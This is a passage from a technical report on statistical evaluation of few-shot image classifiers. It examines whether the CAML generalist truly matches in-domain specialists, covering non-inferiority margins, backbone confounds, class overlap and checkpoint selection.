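The count of 8 of 11 requires a margin of at least 2.1 points, because of the one-shot result on Paintings. It stays at eight in both the one-shot and higher-shot settings until the margin reaches 5.5 points, so it doesn't depend on one carefully chosen cut-off. But a margin of 2 points, a natural round number to choose in advance, would have given 7 of 11 at one shot.

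### Setting the margin

A margin is the largest shortfall that users would accept to avoid training a specialist. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, sets a margin of 2 points of accuracy before the comparison and recommends a smaller one where a wrong action costs much more than a human review. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives "within 2% of baseline accuracy" as an example, but recommends basing the margin on a practical requirement rather than a round number.

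For a generalist, the evaluator can often calculate the margin from costs. Suppose that training a specialist costs C, that each misclassified image costs c to put right, and that the model will classify n images in its lifetime. The specialist pays for itself only if it improves accuracy by more than

$$\delta = \frac{C}{n\,c}$$

Whether the same scores count as a match depends on how many images will be classified. If training costs €5,000, each error costs €1 and there are 100,000 images, the largest acceptable shortfall, δ, is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. CAML would then match the one-shot specialist on every benchmark except ChestX, CIFAR-FS and Aircraft. For a service that classifies 10 million images at the same costs, δ is only 0.05 percentage points, so a shortfall of half a point is far too large.

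The margin also has to suit the benchmark. The specialist misclassifies only 1.6% of queries in 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, so a generalist could make more than twice as many errors and still be within a 2-point margin. "Within 2%" is ambiguous because it could mean 2 percentage points or 2% of the specialist's accuracy, which is about 2 points on miniImageNet but only half a point on 1-shot ChestX. An evaluator should state the margin in percentage points and, if the benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, set one for each.

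### Testing whether the shortfall is smaller than the margin

Finding no significant difference in an ordinary significance test does not establish a match, though it is often reported as one. Knopov and Shvai (2026) explain in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* that a small, noisy experiment can miss a large difference. The remedy is to assume that the generalist falls short by at least the margin, and to report a match only if the data contradict that assumption.

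Let Δ be the generalist's true accuracy minus the specialist's. A non-inferiority test has these two hypotheses:

$$H_0:\ \Delta \le -\delta \qquad\qquad H_1:\ \Delta > -\delta$$

The evaluator computes a 90% confidence interval for Δ and rejects H₀ if the lower end is above −δ. This non-inferiority test has a 5% risk of wrongly declaring a match when the true shortfall equals the margin. An equivalence test requires the whole interval to lie between −δ and +δ, so a generalist that is much better than the specialist would fail it. Non-inferiority is the right choice here because a generalist that beats the specialist is also acceptable. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends this kind of test when a model has another advantage, such as lower cost, over the one it might replace.

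Here are four invented results with a margin of 2 points.

| Measured difference | 90% interval | Does the interval exclude zero? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 to +0.5 | No | Match |
| −0.5 | −4.5 to +3.5 | No | Undecided |
| −1.0 | −1.4 to −0.6 | Yes | Match |
| −6.0 | −8.0 to −4.0 | Yes | Shortfall too large |

The first two rows have the same measured difference, and an ordinary test would not find it significant in either row. Only the first experiment was precise enough to establish a match. In the third row the generalist is certainly worse, but by too little to matter.

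The interval must include variation between training runs as well as variation from which test tasks were drawn. Fifty and colleagues report one main version of CAML and give no uncertainty for P>M>F, so their paper doesn't contain enough information to calculate this interval. As a rough guide, if each model's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the 90% interval for a difference between two single runs would be about ±2.3 points. With a margin of 2 points, CAML would then match the specialist at one shot on the five benchmarks where it scored higher and fall too far short on three, while CUB, meta-iNat and Paintings would be undecided. With a standard deviation of half a point, CUB and meta-iNat would become matches and only Paintings would remain undecided.

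The smaller figure may be more accurate for CAML. Its versions with fixed and learned label vectors differed by at most 0.4 points on meta-iNat, tiered meta-iNat and ChestX, but by three points on 1-shot Aircraft. The specialists' variation is unknown and could be larger because meta-training changes their whole backbone.

More runs narrow the interval. If both models have the same run-to-run standard deviation σ and the generalist's true shortfall is g, the number of runs that each model needs for an 80% chance of establishing a match is roughly

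$$n \approx \frac{12.4\,\sigma^2}{(\delta-g)^2}$$

If σ is one point and the margin is 2 points, four runs are enough when the models are truly equal, but 13 are needed when the generalist is one point worse. Knopov and Shvai re-examined an experiment that had too few runs. It compared two training methods with two runs each, on a score from 0 to 1. The methods differed by less than 0.006, within the margin of 0.01, but the equivalence test gave a p-value of 0.33. Given the variation in those runs, two runs per method had only about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence. An 80% chance would have required 12 runs each, even if the methods were identical.

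To claim that the generalist matches in-domain training on every benchmark, an evaluator can run each test at the 5% level, because a single failure defeats the claim. An evaluator who plans to report the number of benchmarks on which it matches should use a stricter level for each test, because the generalist can pass some tests by chance. Suppose that its true shortfall equals the margin on all 11 benchmarks. If the tests are independent and each is run at the 5% level, it has a 43% chance (1 − 0.95¹¹) of passing at least one.

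### Averages and the worst case

The medians in the table suggest that CAML is as good as the specialists, and the means suggest that it is slightly worse. Neither describes what most users would experience, because CAML's accuracy ranges from 16.5 points below the specialist's to 10.4 points above it. With one example per class, CAML misclassifies 36.7% of aircraft images, compared with 20.2% for the specialist. On CIFAR-FS, the error rates are 29.2% for CAML and 15.7% for the specialist. CAML does better on Pascal VOC, with an error rate of 17.4% compared with 27.8%.

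The mean is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Removing Aircraft raises the one-shot mean from −1.3 to +0.2 points, while removing Pascal VOC lowers it to −2.5. The Pascal VOC result may be unreliable because the specialist there did no better than the untrained CLIP baseline. A better specialist could remove much of CAML's largest win.

Averaging also hides how poorly CAML does on ChestX. Its 5-shot accuracy there is 22.2%, only 2.2 points above guessing, while the specialist's is 12.1 points above. Going from one labelled X-ray per class to five raised CAML's accuracy by 0.7 points and the specialist's by 5.1. CAML is useless on this benchmark, but its gap of about 10 points to the specialist lowers the mean about as much as the gap on 5-shot Aircraft, where CAML still classified 79.1% of images correctly.

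An evaluator should report the worst difference alongside the mean and name the benchmark where it occurs. For CAML, the worst difference is −16.5 points at one shot and −10.2 at five, both on Aircraft. The worst case is a poor way to compare two studies, because adding a benchmark can make it worse but never better. Still, a cautious user needs this figure most, especially if their images resemble those in that benchmark.

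### Treating the benchmarks as a sample

Testing on 10,000 tasks per benchmark makes each score precise, but a user with a twelfth dataset wants to know how much the result depends on which 11 datasets Fifty and colleagues chose. A simple way to estimate this is to treat the 11 differences as a random sample from all the datasets they might have used. With mean D̄ and standard deviation s over B benchmarks, the 95% interval for the average difference is

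$$\bar D \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{B}}$$

For 11 benchmarks, the critical value t is 2.23. The standard deviation s is 8.0 points at one shot, which gives an interval from −6.7 to +4.0. At five shots s is 5.2, and the interval is −4.9 to +2.1. The scores are therefore compatible with the generalist being either clearly worse or clearly better on average. A non-inferiority test on the one-shot mean would succeed only with a margin above 5.7 points.

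The count is just as uncertain. If 8 of 11 randomly chosen datasets are matches, the 95% interval for the proportion of matches among all datasets runs from 39% to 94%. The range for one new dataset is wider still, because a single dataset can be far from the average. If differences follow a normal distribution, the one-shot difference on a new dataset would fall between −20 and +17 points with 95% probability, a range too wide to help a user decide whether to train a specialist.

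These intervals are probably too narrow, because the 11 benchmarks come from only eight collections. *Beyond Point Estimates* addresses a similar problem, images that come in related groups, by computing results for each group and measuring the variation between groups. The same approach here would average the benchmarks that share a source and leave out the mixture of Pascal VOC and Paintings.

| Unit | Shots | Mean difference | 95% interval |
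|---|---|---|---|
| 11 benchmarks | 1 | −1.3 | −6.7 to +4.0 |
| 11 benchmarks | 5 | −1.4 | −4.9 to +2.1 |
| 8 collections | 1 | −2.8 | −10.2 to +4.5 |
| 8 collections | 5 | −2.6 | −7.3 to +2.2 |

Even the wider intervals assume that the benchmarks were drawn at random, but Fifty and colleagues chose mostly well-known ones. These may suit a backbone trained on web images better than a hospital's or a factory's own pictures would, and no formula corrects for that. Knopov and Shvai note that resampling a benchmark's images, or drawing new ones from the same source, cannot reveal the uncertainty from the choice of benchmark. That requires several benchmarks or an explicit model of how benchmarks arise.

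More tasks per benchmark would not help either. With a standard deviation of 8 points between benchmarks, narrowing the one-shot interval to ±2 points would take more than 60 independent datasets, and few evaluators could train that many specialists. A more practical approach is to make claims about particular kinds of image, such as wildlife photographs, and test several independent datasets of each kind.

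### The share of the in-domain gain

A user can judge from the margin whether a generalist is good enough, but not whether it learned as much as the specialist did. The generalist's share of the in-domain gain measures how much it learned relative to the specialist. This share is (G − F)/(S − F), where F, G and S are again the accuracies of the frozen baseline, the generalist and the specialist. The following scores are invented.

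| Benchmark | F | G | S | In-domain gain | Share | Share if G is 0.5 points lower or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60.0% | 76.0% | 80.0% | 20 points | 80% | 77.5% to 82.5% |
| B | 85.0% | 88.0% | 90.0% | 5 points | 60% | 50% to 70% |
| C | 97.0% | 97.5% | 98.0% | 1 point | 50% | 0% to 100% |

An error of half a point hardly affects the share on A but makes it meaningless on C.

The share and the margin can also lead to opposite conclusions. With a margin of 2 points, the generalist fails on A, where it achieved most of a large gain, and matches on C, where there was little to gain. A generalist matches if

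$$\frac{G-F}{S-F} \ge 1-\frac{\delta}{S-F}$$

This requires a share of at least 90% on A but only −100% on C, where the generalist would count as matching in-domain training even if its few-shot training had made it a point worse than the frozen baseline. When the margin is larger than the in-domain gain, we therefore can't conclude from a match that the generalist learned to replace in-domain training.

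To test a claim about the share without dividing by a small number, the evaluator can choose a minimum share r in advance and test whether this quantity is above zero:

$$(G-F) - r\,(S-F) = G-(1-r)F-rS$$

With r at 0.7, the generalist's gain minus r times the in-domain gain is 2.0 points on A, −0.5 on B and −0.2 on C. If each accuracy has an independent standard error of 0.3 points, the 90% intervals are ±0.6 points. The generalist clearly passes on A, but B and C are undecided. The precision is the same on all three benchmarks, so the small gain on C leaves the result undecided instead of producing an unreliable percentage.

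To summarize several benchmarks, the evaluator should add up the gains before dividing. Here the generalist gained 19.5 points in total and the specialists gained 26, a share of 75%. Averaging the three shares instead gives 63%, because the unstable figure from C then counts as much as the reliable one from A. Neither calculation is possible for CAML, because the specialists had a different backbone.

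### The three large losses

Fifty and colleagues blame the pre-trained features for all three failures. They attribute the loss on CIFAR-FS to its tiny images, and the losses on Aircraft and ChestX to the captions used to train CLIP. CLIP places images with similar captions close together. A web caption may not identify an airliner as a Boeing 737 or an Airbus A380, so training on such captions does little to separate the two. As evidence, they plot CLIP's features in two dimensions and find that the chest X-ray classes do not separate. A larger backbone separated the aircraft types better and raised CAML's accuracy on them, but did not help with X-rays.

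The captions are plausibly one cause, but they can't be the only one. At five shots, a nearest-centroid classifier on the same CLIP features beat CAML by 2.9 points on Aircraft and 3.6 on ChestX. So the features contained useful information that CAML's transformer didn't use, perhaps because it hadn't learned to attend to such details from any of its four training datasets.

Chest X-rays seem to be hard for any learner without in-domain training or fine-tuning. Woerner and colleagues tested six learners with a stronger backbone on a different set of chest X-rays, and all scored between 20.6% and 22.4% at one shot. Hu and colleagues meta-trained a model on miniImageNet and then fine-tuned it on each task. It reached 27.3% on ChestX at five shots, about halfway between CAML and the specialist. The specialist's score also needs checking, because ChestX may have too few classes for separate training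 and test sets.

### What is left of the claim

Based on the scores, Fifty and colleagues suggest that a learner can pick up about as much new visual information from a support set as from meta-training on in-domain data, and they consider such learners ready for deployment in the way that language models are. They acknowledge that CAML lags behind on X-rays and low-resolution images. In the notes to their released code, they make the more modest claim that CAML is "competitive with" learners trained on each benchmark.

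The first conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because similar accuracy doesn't imply similar learning where the backbone already accounts for most of the accuracy. The eight successes also include miniImageNet and tiered-ImageNet, whose classes CAML trained on. Excluding them leaves six successes on nine benchmarks.

Whether CAML is ready for deployment depends on the user's images. A wildlife identification service could reasonably have used it in place of the specialist models tested here. A service that accepts any image would have had no advance warning of its failure on tasks like ChestX, where CAML still returns answers, as it does for birds, but almost four in five are wrong.

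The scores do support a narrower claim. On eight of 11 benchmarks, a single learner without in-domain training came within 2.1 points of a specialist or beat it, and on the other three it fell short by 5.5 to 16.5 points at one shot. That is still impressive, because in 2023 it was not obvious that any fixed learner could do this without fine-tuning. However, a comparison between models with different backbones cannot show how much of the result is due to CAML and how much to CLIP.

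## Separating the learner from its pre-training

Fifty and colleagues gave CAML a CLIP backbone and the specialists a DINO backbone. Both are ViT-base networks, but CLIP learned from captioned web images, and DINO learned from the roughly one million images of ImageNet-1K (the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet) without their labels. The published gap between CAML and a specialist therefore has two parts. With G and S again for the accuracies of the generalist and the specialist, and the backbone as a subscript,

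$$G_{\text{CLIP}}-S_{\text{DINO}}=(G_{\text{CLIP}}-S_{\text{CLIP}})+(S_{\text{CLIP}}-S_{\text{DINO}})$$

The first bracket compares the two learners on one backbone, which is what an evaluator wants. The second compares two backbones after the same training. Fifty and colleagues measured only the sum of the two. For two benchmarks, however, Hu and colleagues also trained specialists on a CLIP backbone, and their supplement contains the missing score.

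| Benchmark | CAML on CLIP | Specialist on CLIP | Specialist on DINO | Published difference | Difference on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, 1-shot | 96.2% | 93.1% | 95.3% | +0.9 | +3.1 |
| miniImageNet, 5-shot | 98.6% | 98.1% | 98.4% | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | 70.8% | 85.3% | 84.3% | −13.5 | −14.5 |
| CIFAR-FS, 5-shot | 85.5% | 93.2% | 92.2% | −6.7 | −7.7 |

Using the same backbone changes the differences by 0.3 to 2.2 points. This doesn't change any of the winners, but 2.2 points is larger than many reasonable margins. The correction is approximate because the two teams drew different test tasks and may have used different versions of CLIP. Hu and colleagues say that CLIP's training images came from YFCC100M, a collection of Flickr uploads, while Luo and colleagues describe the training set as 400 million image-text pairs.

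When all three models use CLIP, we can also estimate how much of the gain from in-domain training CAML achieves. The estimate for CIFAR-FS is 47% with one shot and 37% with five. For 1-shot miniImageNet it is 140%, but CAML had trained on that benchmark's test classes.

### Why the specialists had a DINO backbone

Fifty and colleagues say they kept DINO because Hu and colleagues had found it preferable to CLIP. Hu and colleagues' results don't support this for ViT-base. Their specialists averaged 80.0% on Meta-Dataset with CLIP and 79.2% with DINO, though the individual scores in the supplement average 79.5% for DINO, so the true gap is about half a point. DINO was 0.3 points ahead on 5-shot miniImageNet, and CLIP was 1.0 points ahead on 5-shot CIFAR-FS. Hu and colleagues did make DINO their default, but with the smaller ViT-small, citing economy.

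DINO was clearly better only before meta-training. These are the average accuracies of the two ViT-base backbones on Meta-Dataset:

| Few-shot training | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 58.5% |
| ImageNet tasks | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Tasks from eight datasets | 79.5% | 80.0% |

The 8.9-point gap between the frozen backbones may be overstated. The frozen CLIP ViT-base scored only 68.4% on flowers, while a smaller CLIP network scored 88.0%, which suggests a fault in how the larger one was run. Even so, meta-training should reduce such a gap, because it can correct features that suit the nearest-centroid rule badly. CAML has to use the features as they are, so the choice of backbone is likely to matter more for CAML than for the specialists.

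### What frozen CLIP features achieve alone

Fifty and colleagues also ran two simple classifiers, nearest-centroid and a support vector machine (SVM), on unmodified CLIP features without any few-shot training. The table compares both with the specialists, using the 2.1-point margin required for CAML's count of eight.

| Classifier on CLIP features | Within 2.1 points, 1-shot | Within 2.1 points, 5-shot | Mean difference, 1-shot | Mean difference, 5-shot |
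|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid | 2 of 11 | 6 of 11 | −8.3 | −3.2 |
| SVM | 2 of 11 | 8 of 11 | −6.9 | −1.9 |
| CAML | 8 of 11 | 8 of 11 | −1.3 | −1.4 |

At five shots, the SVM matches the specialists on the same eight benchmarks as CAML does, so a standard classifier on downloaded features would have produced half of the headline result. The SVM beats CAML on five of the 11 benchmarks, including Aircraft (82.6% against 79.1%) and ChestX (27.4% against 22.2%), the two where the nearest-centroid rule also beats CAML.

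The one-shot results are much better evidence for CAML. It averages 5.6 points more than the SVM, and both use the same backbone, so the gap doesn't come from the backbone. A likely reason is that a single support image has accidental features, such as its background or lighting, which a simple classifier treats as part of the class. Averaging five images cancels much of this variation. CAML may have learned during training which differences to ignore, which would help most when there is only one example.

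Few-shot training does not always help, even with a good backbone. Fifty and colleagues retrained GPICL, an older learner that also treats the support set as a sequence, with the same CLIP features and training data as CAML. GPICL's one-shot accuracy averages 63.0%, while the untrained nearest-centroid rule averages 66.7%. Without that baseline, a reader might credit GPICL's training for accuracy that came from CLIP.

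### Changing CAML's backbone

CAML's scores also depend heavily on its backbone. Fifty and colleagues trained it with two others, a ResNet-34 pre-trained on ImageNet-1K and a much larger ViT-huge pre-trained on Laion-2b, a set of about two billion captioned web images. The table gives one-shot accuracies on eight of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | CAML, ResNet-34 | CAML, ViT-base (CLIP) | CAML, ViT-huge | Specialist, ViT-base (DINO) |
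|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 45.1% | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-FS | 61.8% | 70.8% | 83.3% | 84.3% |
| CUB | 75.4% | 91.8% | 95.8% | 92.3% |
| tiered meta-iNat | 72.3% | 81.9% | 89.3% | 74.8% |
| Paintings | 46.1% | 51.1% | 54.7% | 53.2% |
| Pascal VOC | 77.4% | 82.6% | 83.4% | 72.2% |
| tiered-ImageNet | 96.1% | 95.4% | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| ChestX | 21.8% | 21.5% | 21.6% | 27.0% |

With ViT-huge, CAML goes from 16.5 points behind the specialist on Aircraft to 2.0 points ahead. At five shots, it beats the published specialists on every benchmark except ChestX, which raises the count to 10 of 11 even without allowing a margin for near misses. The learner's design is the same with both encoders.

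Fifty and colleagues present these scores as a study of backbones and don't claim to beat the specialists on 10 of 11. That claim would be unfair, because the specialists used a much smaller network and would probably improve with a better one too. When Hu and colleagues replaced DINO with labelled pre-training on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, their specialist's one-shot accuracy on CIFAR-FS rose from 84.3% to 92.3%. ViT-huge also differs from the CLIP backbone in size and training data, and Fifty and colleagues say they don't know which difference helped.

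A later test of CAML with a ViT-huge backbone leaves a similar uncertainty. Wang and colleagues compared it with a nearest-neighbour rule on frozen features from a smaller, base-size SigLIP model. In 5-way 1-shot tasks, CAML led by 91.3% to 85.1% on the six standard datasets, while SigLIP led by 72.6% to 66.3% on the six new ones. Nearly all of SigLIP's lead comes from the yoga poses. On the other five new datasets, CAML averages 74.5% and SigLIP 74.6%. They did not run the nearest-neighbour rule on CAML's own backbone, so we can't tell from their results what CAML's training added on either group.

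### Comparing backbones with adaptation methods

Luo and colleagues made a broader comparison of backbones by fine-tuning ten pre-trained models on the FewTrans tasks.

| Pre-trained model | Training images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 68.9% |
| MAE, Swin, EsViT, ConvNeXt and iBOT | 1 million | 77.4% to 78.0% |
| BiT ResNet-101 | 14 million | 79.5% |
| CLIP ViT-base, with its text encoder | 400 million | 82.7% |
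| DINOv2-small | 142 million | 82.8% |
| DINOv2-base | 142 million | 85.3% |

Apart from the older ResNet-50, the models trained on ImageNet-1K score within 0.6 points of one another, although they differ in architecture and training method. Models trained on more images score 1.5 to 7.3 points above the best of these. The eight adaptation methods mentioned earlier, all applied to CLIP's image encoder, differ by at most 1.3 points. Training just a linear classifier on the frozen encoder scores lower, at 77.2%. Luo and colleagues conclude that the choice of pre-trained model matters most.

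The amount of data can't be the only cause, because DINOv2 beat CLIP with about a third as many images. The kind of data and the training method also differed. CLIP's score also benefits from class names, which an image-only learner wouldn't have. With the image encoder alone, CLIP averages 81.0%, and its accuracy on Aircraft drops from 78.8% to 70.7%, about the same as DINOv2-base. The image-only scores are therefore the better guide for choosing a backbone for a nearest-centroid learner or for CAML.

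In the universal setting, the learner matters about as much as the backbone. The methods in these results may end up so close because fine-tuning lets every method change the features. Without fine-tuning, learners on the same frozen CLIP backbone differ widely. CAML's one-shot average over the 11 benchmarks is 73.6%, 10.6 points above GPICL's. Replacing CAML's ResNet-34 with ViT-huge raises its average by 12.4 points on the ten benchmarks with one-shot scores for both backbones.

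### Three grades of class overlap

A backbone or learner may do well on a benchmark because it has already trained on the benchmark's contents. This class overlap comes in three grades:

- Same images: the training data include the test pictures themselves.
- Same classes: the training data include other pictures of the test categories.
- Related classes: the training data include similar categories, such as other species of bird.

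Overlap between pre-training and test classes raises scores much more when the backbone was trained with labels. Hu and colleagues tested two frozen ViT-base backbones trained on the same ImageNet-1K images, one with labels and one (DINO) without. On Meta-Dataset's ImageNet test classes, which overlap with the pre-training classes, the labelled backbone scored 89.1% and DINO 74.9%. On the other nine datasets, the labelled backbone averaged 65.1% and DINO 66.5%.

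Hu and colleagues argue that seeing the test images without labels does not contribute significantly to their strong results. Their evidence is that CLIP, whose training data they believe don't contain ImageNet, performs about as well as DINO. This is true of their meta-trained models, which scored 74.8% with CLIP and 73.6% with DINO on the ImageNet test classes. But with frozen backbones, CLIP scored 60.7% and DINO 74.9%, so the argument is weaker for learners that leave the backbone unchanged. If CLIP's training set was really 400 million image-text pairs from the web, it may also have contained some ImageNet pictures.

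CAML has the strongest kind of overlap with miniImageNet and tiered-ImageNet, because its ImageNet training data included the test images of both, with labels. Every task assigns labels afresh, so CAML couldn't memorise a fixed label for each class, but it could learn which of the test images belong together.

Two other results suggest how much this can help. GPICL, trained on the same tasks, scored 95.6% on 1-shot miniImageNet and 94.6% on tiered-ImageNet, but 19.8% on Aircraft, where guessing gets 20%. CAML with a ResNet-34, which had presumably trained on ImageNet's labels, scored slightly higher on tiered-ImageNet than CAML with CLIP, but 16 points lower on CUB and 18 points lower on Aircraft.

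The table applies the three grades to CAML's four labelled training sets: ImageNet, COCO (MSCOCO in full), Fungi and WikiArt.

| Benchmark | Closest overlap with CAML's labelled training data | One-shot difference from the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | Same images, in ImageNet | +0.9 |
| tiered-ImageNet | Same images, in ImageNet | +1.9 |
| Pascal VOC | Same classes, in COCO | +10.4 |
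| Pascal + Paintings | Same classes, in COCO | +3.1 |
| Paintings | Same classes, but as photographs | −2.1 |
| CUB | Some of the same species and a few of the same images, in ImageNet | −0.5 |
| meta-iNat | Related animals, in ImageNet | 0.0 |
| tiered meta-iNat | Related animals, in ImageNet | +7.1 |
| CIFAR-FS | Many of the same classes, at much higher resolution | −13.5 |
| Aircraft | Related classes only, such as airliners in general | −16.5 |
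| ChestX | None | −5.5 |

The entry for Pascal VOC matters most because CAML's largest win is on that dataset. All 20 Pascal categories are among COCO's 80, a few under slightly different names, so the test uses new photographs of familiar kinds of object. Both collections also took pictures from Flickr, so an evaluator should run an image-matching program to look for shared photographs.

Leaving X-rays aside, the worst results on photographs came where the overlap was slight (Aircraft) or the images looked very different (CIFAR-FS). But 11 benchmarks are too few to separate the effect of overlap from their other differences. Tiered meta-iNat is a counterexample, since CAML clearly leads there even though the overlap is only fairly distant. A direct test would be to retrain CAML without the 20 test classes of miniImageNet, leaving 980 ImageNet classes, and measure how far its accuracy on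 those 20 falls.

A better backbone's pre-training data won't necessarily overlap less with the test datasets. Luo and colleagues describe DINOv2's training data as 142 million curated images. DINOv2's developers collected many of them by searching a large pool of web images for ones resembling those in existing datasets, including ImageNet. Some of DINOv2's lead on standard benchmarks may therefore come from training on images chosen to resemble those benchmarks.

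### Whether overlap matters

Hu and colleagues accept that class overlap breaks the usual definition of few-shot learning, but they consider it almost unavoidable with large-scale pre-training. They see it as a problem for comparing meta-learning algorithms, but not for measuring how well a system builds a classifier from a few labels. For example, a biologist sorting photographs of common birds would have no reason to mind if the backbone had already seen those species.

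This argument is sound as long as the user's classes overlap with the training data about as much as the benchmark's do. Based on the scores that Wang and colleagues report for CAML, a service's one-shot accuracy would be about 91% if all its tasks resembled the standard datasets, but about 79% if half resembled the new datasets. The new datasets may be harder for other reasons too, but an evaluator should still estimate how many users will bring unfamiliar classes.

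The argument fails for claims about learning new concepts, such as the claim Fifty and colleagues make for CAML. Accuracy on miniImageNet can't support such a claim, because the test classes were not new to CAML. Hu and colleagues recommend a controlled setting for research on meta-learning, where the pre-training data comes from a different domain or only from categories that are not in the test.

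Another option is to remove classes from a pre-trained model. Wang and colleagues describe work by Kravets and colleagues, who made CLIP unlearn material that overlapped with the tests and found that existing few-shot methods then did substantially worse. The drop may overstate the effect of overlap, because unlearning can also damage features that the model needs for unrelated classes. Wang and colleagues instead chose unfamiliar datasets, which leaves the model intact but makes it harder to know how much overlap remains.

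### Training the backbone further

Some universal learners train the backbone further on few-shot tasks before testing. Fifty and colleagues tried this with the nearest-centroid learner, updating CLIP on the same four datasets they used for CAML. The one-shot results were mixed.

| Benchmark | Frozen CLIP | CLIP after further training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 85.3% | 92.1% | +6.8 |
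| tiered-ImageNet | 87.3% | 93.5% | +6.2 |
| Pascal VOC | 72.2% | 77.9% | +5.7 |
| CIFAR-FS | 57.7% | 62.9% | +5.2 |
| ChestX | 22.7% | 22.4% | −0.3 |
| Pascal + Paintings | 52.2% | 49.6% | −2.6 |
| meta-iNat | 84.5% | 78.4% | −6.1 |
| tiered meta-iNat | 73.8% | 66.3% | −7.5 |
| Paintings | 48.3% | 38.3% | −10.0 |
| Aircraft | 62.4% | 37.9% | −24.5 |
| CUB | 87.0% | 59.4% | −27.6 |

Accuracy rose on the four benchmarks of everyday things, whose classes mostly appear in ImageNet or COCO, and fell on the rest. Fifty and colleagues believe the training distorted CLIP's features and made the network forget distinctions it had learned from a much larger collection.

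For example, suppose a backbone describes an aircraft photograph with two numbers, the first for the background and the second for the engines. The support image of type A has features (0, 0), that of type B has (0.5, 1), and a query of type B has (0.1, 1). The squared distances from the query are 1.01 to A and 0.16 to B, so the classifier correctly picks B, the closer one. But ImageNet puts all airliners in one class, so training on it does not reward keeping the engine number and may shrink it to a tenth of its value. The squared distances then become 0.02 to A and 0.16 to B, and the classifier wrongly picks A.

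Something similar may explain the drop on Paintings, even though the training data included WikiArt. WikiArt pictures are usually labelled by artist, genre and style, while those in Paintings are labelled by the object they show. Training a network to group pictures by style could make it worse at grouping them by object.

Further training doesn't always do such damage. When Hu and colleagues meta-trained CLIP ViT-base on ImageNet tasks, its accuracy rose from 80.3% to 90.2% on CUB and from 54.1% to 65.8% on Aircraft. Their starting scores may have been too low, as the result on flowers suggests. Their ImageNet tasks also came from Meta-Dataset and were often fine-grained, which would train the network to keep small details, whereas Fifty and colleagues drew classes at random. The learning rates differed too, and neither team tested which of these factors mattered.

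On 1-shot CUB tasks, CAML beats the nearest-centroid learner by 32.4 points when that learner's backbone has been trained further, but by only 4.8 points when it uses frozen CLIP. An evaluator should therefore run each baseline with both a frozen and a trainable backbone, and choose between them on validation data.

### An earlier attempt at a controlled comparison

In *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023) tried to remove a similar confound. Earlier papers had reported that ordinary classifier training produced better few-shot learners than meta-learning, but some had used different networks for the two methods. Miranda and colleagues used the same architecture and optimizer for both and trained every model until it converged.

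In this study, "pre-training" means training an ordinary classifier on the benchmark's own training classes, then fitting a new output layer to each support set. This is narrower than the sense used in this report and involves no web-scale data. The meta-learning method was MAML, which looks for starting weights that a few update steps can adapt to a new task. The study therefore compares two ways of using the same labelled data, and provides little evidence about CLIP or DINO.

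The average differences between pre-training and MAML were small across 21 benchmarks. Pre-training was slightly better on the less diverse benchmarks, where the tasks differ less from one another, with an average effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.09. MAML was slightly better on the more diverse ones, with an average effect size of 0.105.

That conclusion is well supported, but the choice of method still mattered a great deal on many individual datasets. The averages are small because large differences in opposite directions cancelled out. On the less diverse benchmarks, d ranges from 1.33 in favour of pre-training, on textures, to 1.04 in favour of MAML, on birds. The mean absolute value of d is 0.63, which is above the conventional threshold for a medium effect.

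The link with diversity is less certain. Miranda and colleagues count a method as better if its mean accuracy is more than one percentage point higher, which usually corresponds to a d of about 0.06. With 300 tasks per method, treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for a d near zero is about ±0.16. Of their 42 results on the more diverse benchmarks, 34 are within that range. On Meta-Dataset, the sign of the difference changed with the random seeds.

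### Testing every learner on more than one backbone

The most direct way to separate a learner from its pre-training is to test every learner on every backbone. For CAML, this would mean training a specialist with a CLIP backbone for each of the other nine benchmarks, and testing both CAML and the frozen-feature baseline with a DINO backbone. Most of the work would be training the specialists, because CAML's transformer needs only one new training run per backbone.

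The evaluator can then compute G − S separately for CLIP and DINO, since averaging the two differences would hide a failure to match on one of them. If the generalist is within the margin on both, the match is less likely to depend on a lucky choice of backbone. If it matches only on CLIP, the evaluator should limit the claim to CLIP.

The backbones should also differ in their pre-training data. Two models trained on similar web images would probably have been trained on many of the same test classes, so agreement between them would be weak evidence. CLIP and DINO are a reasonable pair. A third backbone, trained on data from which the evaluator has removed all the test classes, would support a stronger claim about new concepts, though it would probably score lower and cost far more to train.

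## Choosing when to stop training and which settings to use

The choice of stopping point and learning rate can favour either the generalist or the specialist, even when both share a backbone and are tested on the same tasks. These choices usually depend on validation data. A specialist can use validation classes from the benchmark under test, but a generalist is limited to its own training sources or other unrelated datasets, because the benchmark's data would give it in-domain information.

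### How early stopping can decide a comparison

During meta-training, accuracy on new classes usually rises at first and may later fall as the network becomes too specialised in its training data. Early stopping means saving a copy of the weights (a checkpoint) at regular intervals, testing each one on validation tasks and keeping the best. This works well if validation and test accuracy peak at about the same time. They probably will for a specialist, since its validation and test classes come from one collection, but they may not for a generalist tested on unfamiliar images, as in this invented example.

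| Epoch | Generalist, own validation tasks | Generalist, aircraft test | Specialist, aircraft validation | Specialist, aircraft test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 64% | 70% | 68% |
| 20 | 85% | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| 40 | 88% | 65% | 79% | 75% |
| 80 | 90% | 60% | 77% | 74% |

The program keeps the generalist from epoch 80, which scores 60% on aircraft, and the specialist from epoch 40, which scores 75%. The published gap is 15 points, but the generalist had reached 67% at epoch 20, so the gap between the best checkpoints is only 8. Let G* and S* be the accuracies of the best checkpoints, and let L be the selection loss, the accuracy lost by keeping a different one. Then

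$$G-S=(G^*-S^*)-(L_G-L_S)$$

which here is −15 = −8 − (7 − 0).

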